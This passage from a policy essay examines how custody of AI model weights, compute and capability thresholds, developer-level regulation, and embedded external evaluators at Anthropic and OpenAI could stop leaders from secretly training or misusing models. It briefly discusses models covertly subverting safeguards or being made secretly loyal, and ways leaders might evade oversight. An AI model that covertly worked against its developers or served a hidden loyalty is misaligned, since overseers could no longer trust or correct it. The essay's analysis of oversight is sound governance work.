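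That would stop anyone from removing the copy, but the engineer might have weakened the copy's refusals, on purpose or by accident. Forethought admits that this problem is unsolved and calls for more research on guarding against it. It also suggests not training models without guardrails, which is hard to follow completely because a base model has no trained refusals when pretraining ends.

Custodians could allow experimental copies to run only on a few chips, with full logs, until the copies passed tests of what they refuse to do. Research could then continue without letting a leader use an untested copy to run a huge workforce. A few chips would still be enough for private advice or an attack like the one on Firefox.

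The small distilled model in the earlier example falls far below the compute threshold and may contain none of the locked model's weights. Custodians could extend the rule to any model trained on the locked model's outputs, but they would need reliable records of those outputs. Without them, custodians would have to rely on tests. A distilled model that is weak overall might still be excellent at one dangerous task, so the tests would need thresholds for particular skills as well as for a general score.

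Small models can catch up with larger ones quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and programming within months of o1's release, though it was unlikely to have crossed the compute threshold in most proposed laws. They also mention that systems running dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel may be no safer than one large model. A rule that applies only to individual models would leave a leader free to assemble such a system.

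*A model just under the threshold.* A company that wanted to avoid custody could stop a training run at 99 per cent of the compute threshold. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a model trained with 1 per cent less compute loses about as much ability as the frontier gains in a day. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may have an incentive to keep their models just below a legal threshold. Regulators may therefore want to audit every borderline run, at considerable cost to both sides.

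Testing a model's ability instead of measuring its compute prevents that trick but creates another problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one triggers regulation. Custodians could avoid this by keeping every new model in custody until someone outside the leadership has tested it and found it below the stated level. A quick automatic test could be enough for small experimental models.

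The capability level at which models go into custody could rise with the best open-weight models, because locking up a weaker model achieves little when a leader can download a better one. If the level stayed fixed, the custodians would eventually be guarding hundreds of obsolete models. But if customers or a government department depend on a model, its custodians should keep protecting it against tampering even after its abilities become common.

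### Governing the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating developers instead of models, partly because it is hard to define a new model. They compare AI companies to financial firms, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole business operates. American law often regulates financial firms by size. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. OpenAI would have qualified easily in 2024, when Epoch estimated that it spent $5 billion on research compute alone.

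A company under this kind of regulation might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or using. Between these reports, it might also have to report decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. These duties would apply whether the company called its project a new model, an update or a new training method.

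This approach also covers conduct that has little to do with any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include careless handling of algorithmic secrets, sabotage by insiders, and a developer that secretly abolishes an important internal safeguard. The last is very close to what a leader might do to get around custody. For example, a chief executive might leave the locked weights alone but end code review for one project and move its transcripts outside the custodians' control. A regulator responsible for the whole company could require it to report both steps, which a rule about models might not cover.

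Leaders could try to split their spending among several companies to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that the few frontier developers would find it hard to hide such a scheme. They acknowledge that their answer is weaker for dangerous abilities that spread to many smaller developers. A chief executive who privately rented $2,000 worth of chips for a distillation run would pose a similar problem, although a rule against exporting the company's transcripts might still apply.

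Ball and Ramakrishnan would let a developer decide where one model ends and another begins, as long as an up-to-date public document describes how each publicly available model should behave. That is reasonable for disclosure, but if model weights were in custody, a leader could use the same freedom to draw the boundaries so that a dangerous model isn't locked. Custody also requires the keyholders to know exactly which files to encrypt. A sensible combination would be to supervise all of the company's training and use of outputs, and let the custodians, not the leadership, decide which models to lock.

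Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle how strict the supervision should be. The options they mention range from disclosure to constant inspection like that of nuclear power plants. In between, a company might need a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for its riskiest decisions. In every case, the supervisors have to be able to see the training and stop it.

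### What outsiders can see and stop in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

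Those terms allow METR to see a good deal of training. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks evaluators need to learn how models were trained and how their safeguards work. Its employees may also share information with METR much as they would with a colleague. That could help expose a leader's project, because an engineer with doubts could talk to someone outside the chain of command.

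METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of confidential information. Anthropic removed much of the most useful evidence from METR's first assessment under the new arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on evidence it had to leave out. If METR found signs of a secret training run, it could therefore raise the alarm without being able to publish the proof.

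In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly designed. Such a finding can embarrass a company, but it does not give METR the power to stop a training run.

OpenAI's programme of embedded assessments began on 16 November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these organisations can see checkpoints, source code and training data where an assessment requires it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside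 the company for four months on questions including whether training encourages models to subvert their safeguards.

This gives the assessors direct access to training, which an auditor looking for a secret loyalty would want. But Apollo wants to know whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and a model that a chief executive had made secretly loyal would be doing what that chief executive intended. The assessors might find such a project by accident, but only if it fell within the models and records they had permission to examine.

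OpenAI's assessors have more restricted contact with staff than METR has at Anthropic. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who has not been pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

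These restrictions matter more for misconduct by leaders than for technical faults, because an engineer who suspected the chief executive of wrongdoing would want to speak to an outsider without the company knowing. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the access Sam Altman promised in September.

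OpenAI describes these assessments as a complement to its own safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If OpenAI had to complete one before each training run and an outsider had to accept it, this would work much like the approval of large runs discussed in the previous section. If the leadership both wrote and accepted the safety case, it would leave a useful record but would not restrain them.

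The companies also promised in September's White House accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that this oversight is voluntary and that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see. OpenAI counts its November programme towards its commitments under the accord, so the accord may not bring in any more inspectors.

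Illinois SB 315 provides for audits. The Decoder groups it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. An audit under such a law can show that a company misdescribed its safeguards, but the company doesn't need the auditor's permission to start training.

| Arrangement | Can outsiders see training? | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of it, but not model architecture | No |
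| Four assessors at OpenAI | Yes, within agreed limits | No |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Only what OpenAI shares | Only if OpenAI has to wait for an outsider's acceptance |
| External auditor under the White House accord | Depends on the terms each company agrees | No |
| Audits under Illinois SB 315 | Depends on what the audit covers | No permit needed before training |

The companies also choose most of the people who examine them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators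 as they worked. That might protect trade secrets, but it would also let a leader find out which records the evaluators had opened.

Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is also a concern, because Anthropic pays for the work directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which evaluators argue that those who examine an AI company should have no other significant business with it. For custody, the more important safeguard would be a rule that the chief executive can't dismiss an evaluator or cut off its access without the consent of someone independent.

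In an essay summarised by The Decoder, Dario Amodei proposes going further than transparency laws, with mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. Lobbying by his company, Anthropic, may conflict with this proposal. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that, according to the bill's critics, would make it extremely hard for the American government to block a model's development or release.

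Amodei compares the agency to the one that inspects aircraft before they enter service. A leader who trained a model for private use might never release it, so an inspection at release would come too late or never happen. To enforce custody, the agency would need authority over models that a company uses only internally, and would have to learn about them during training.
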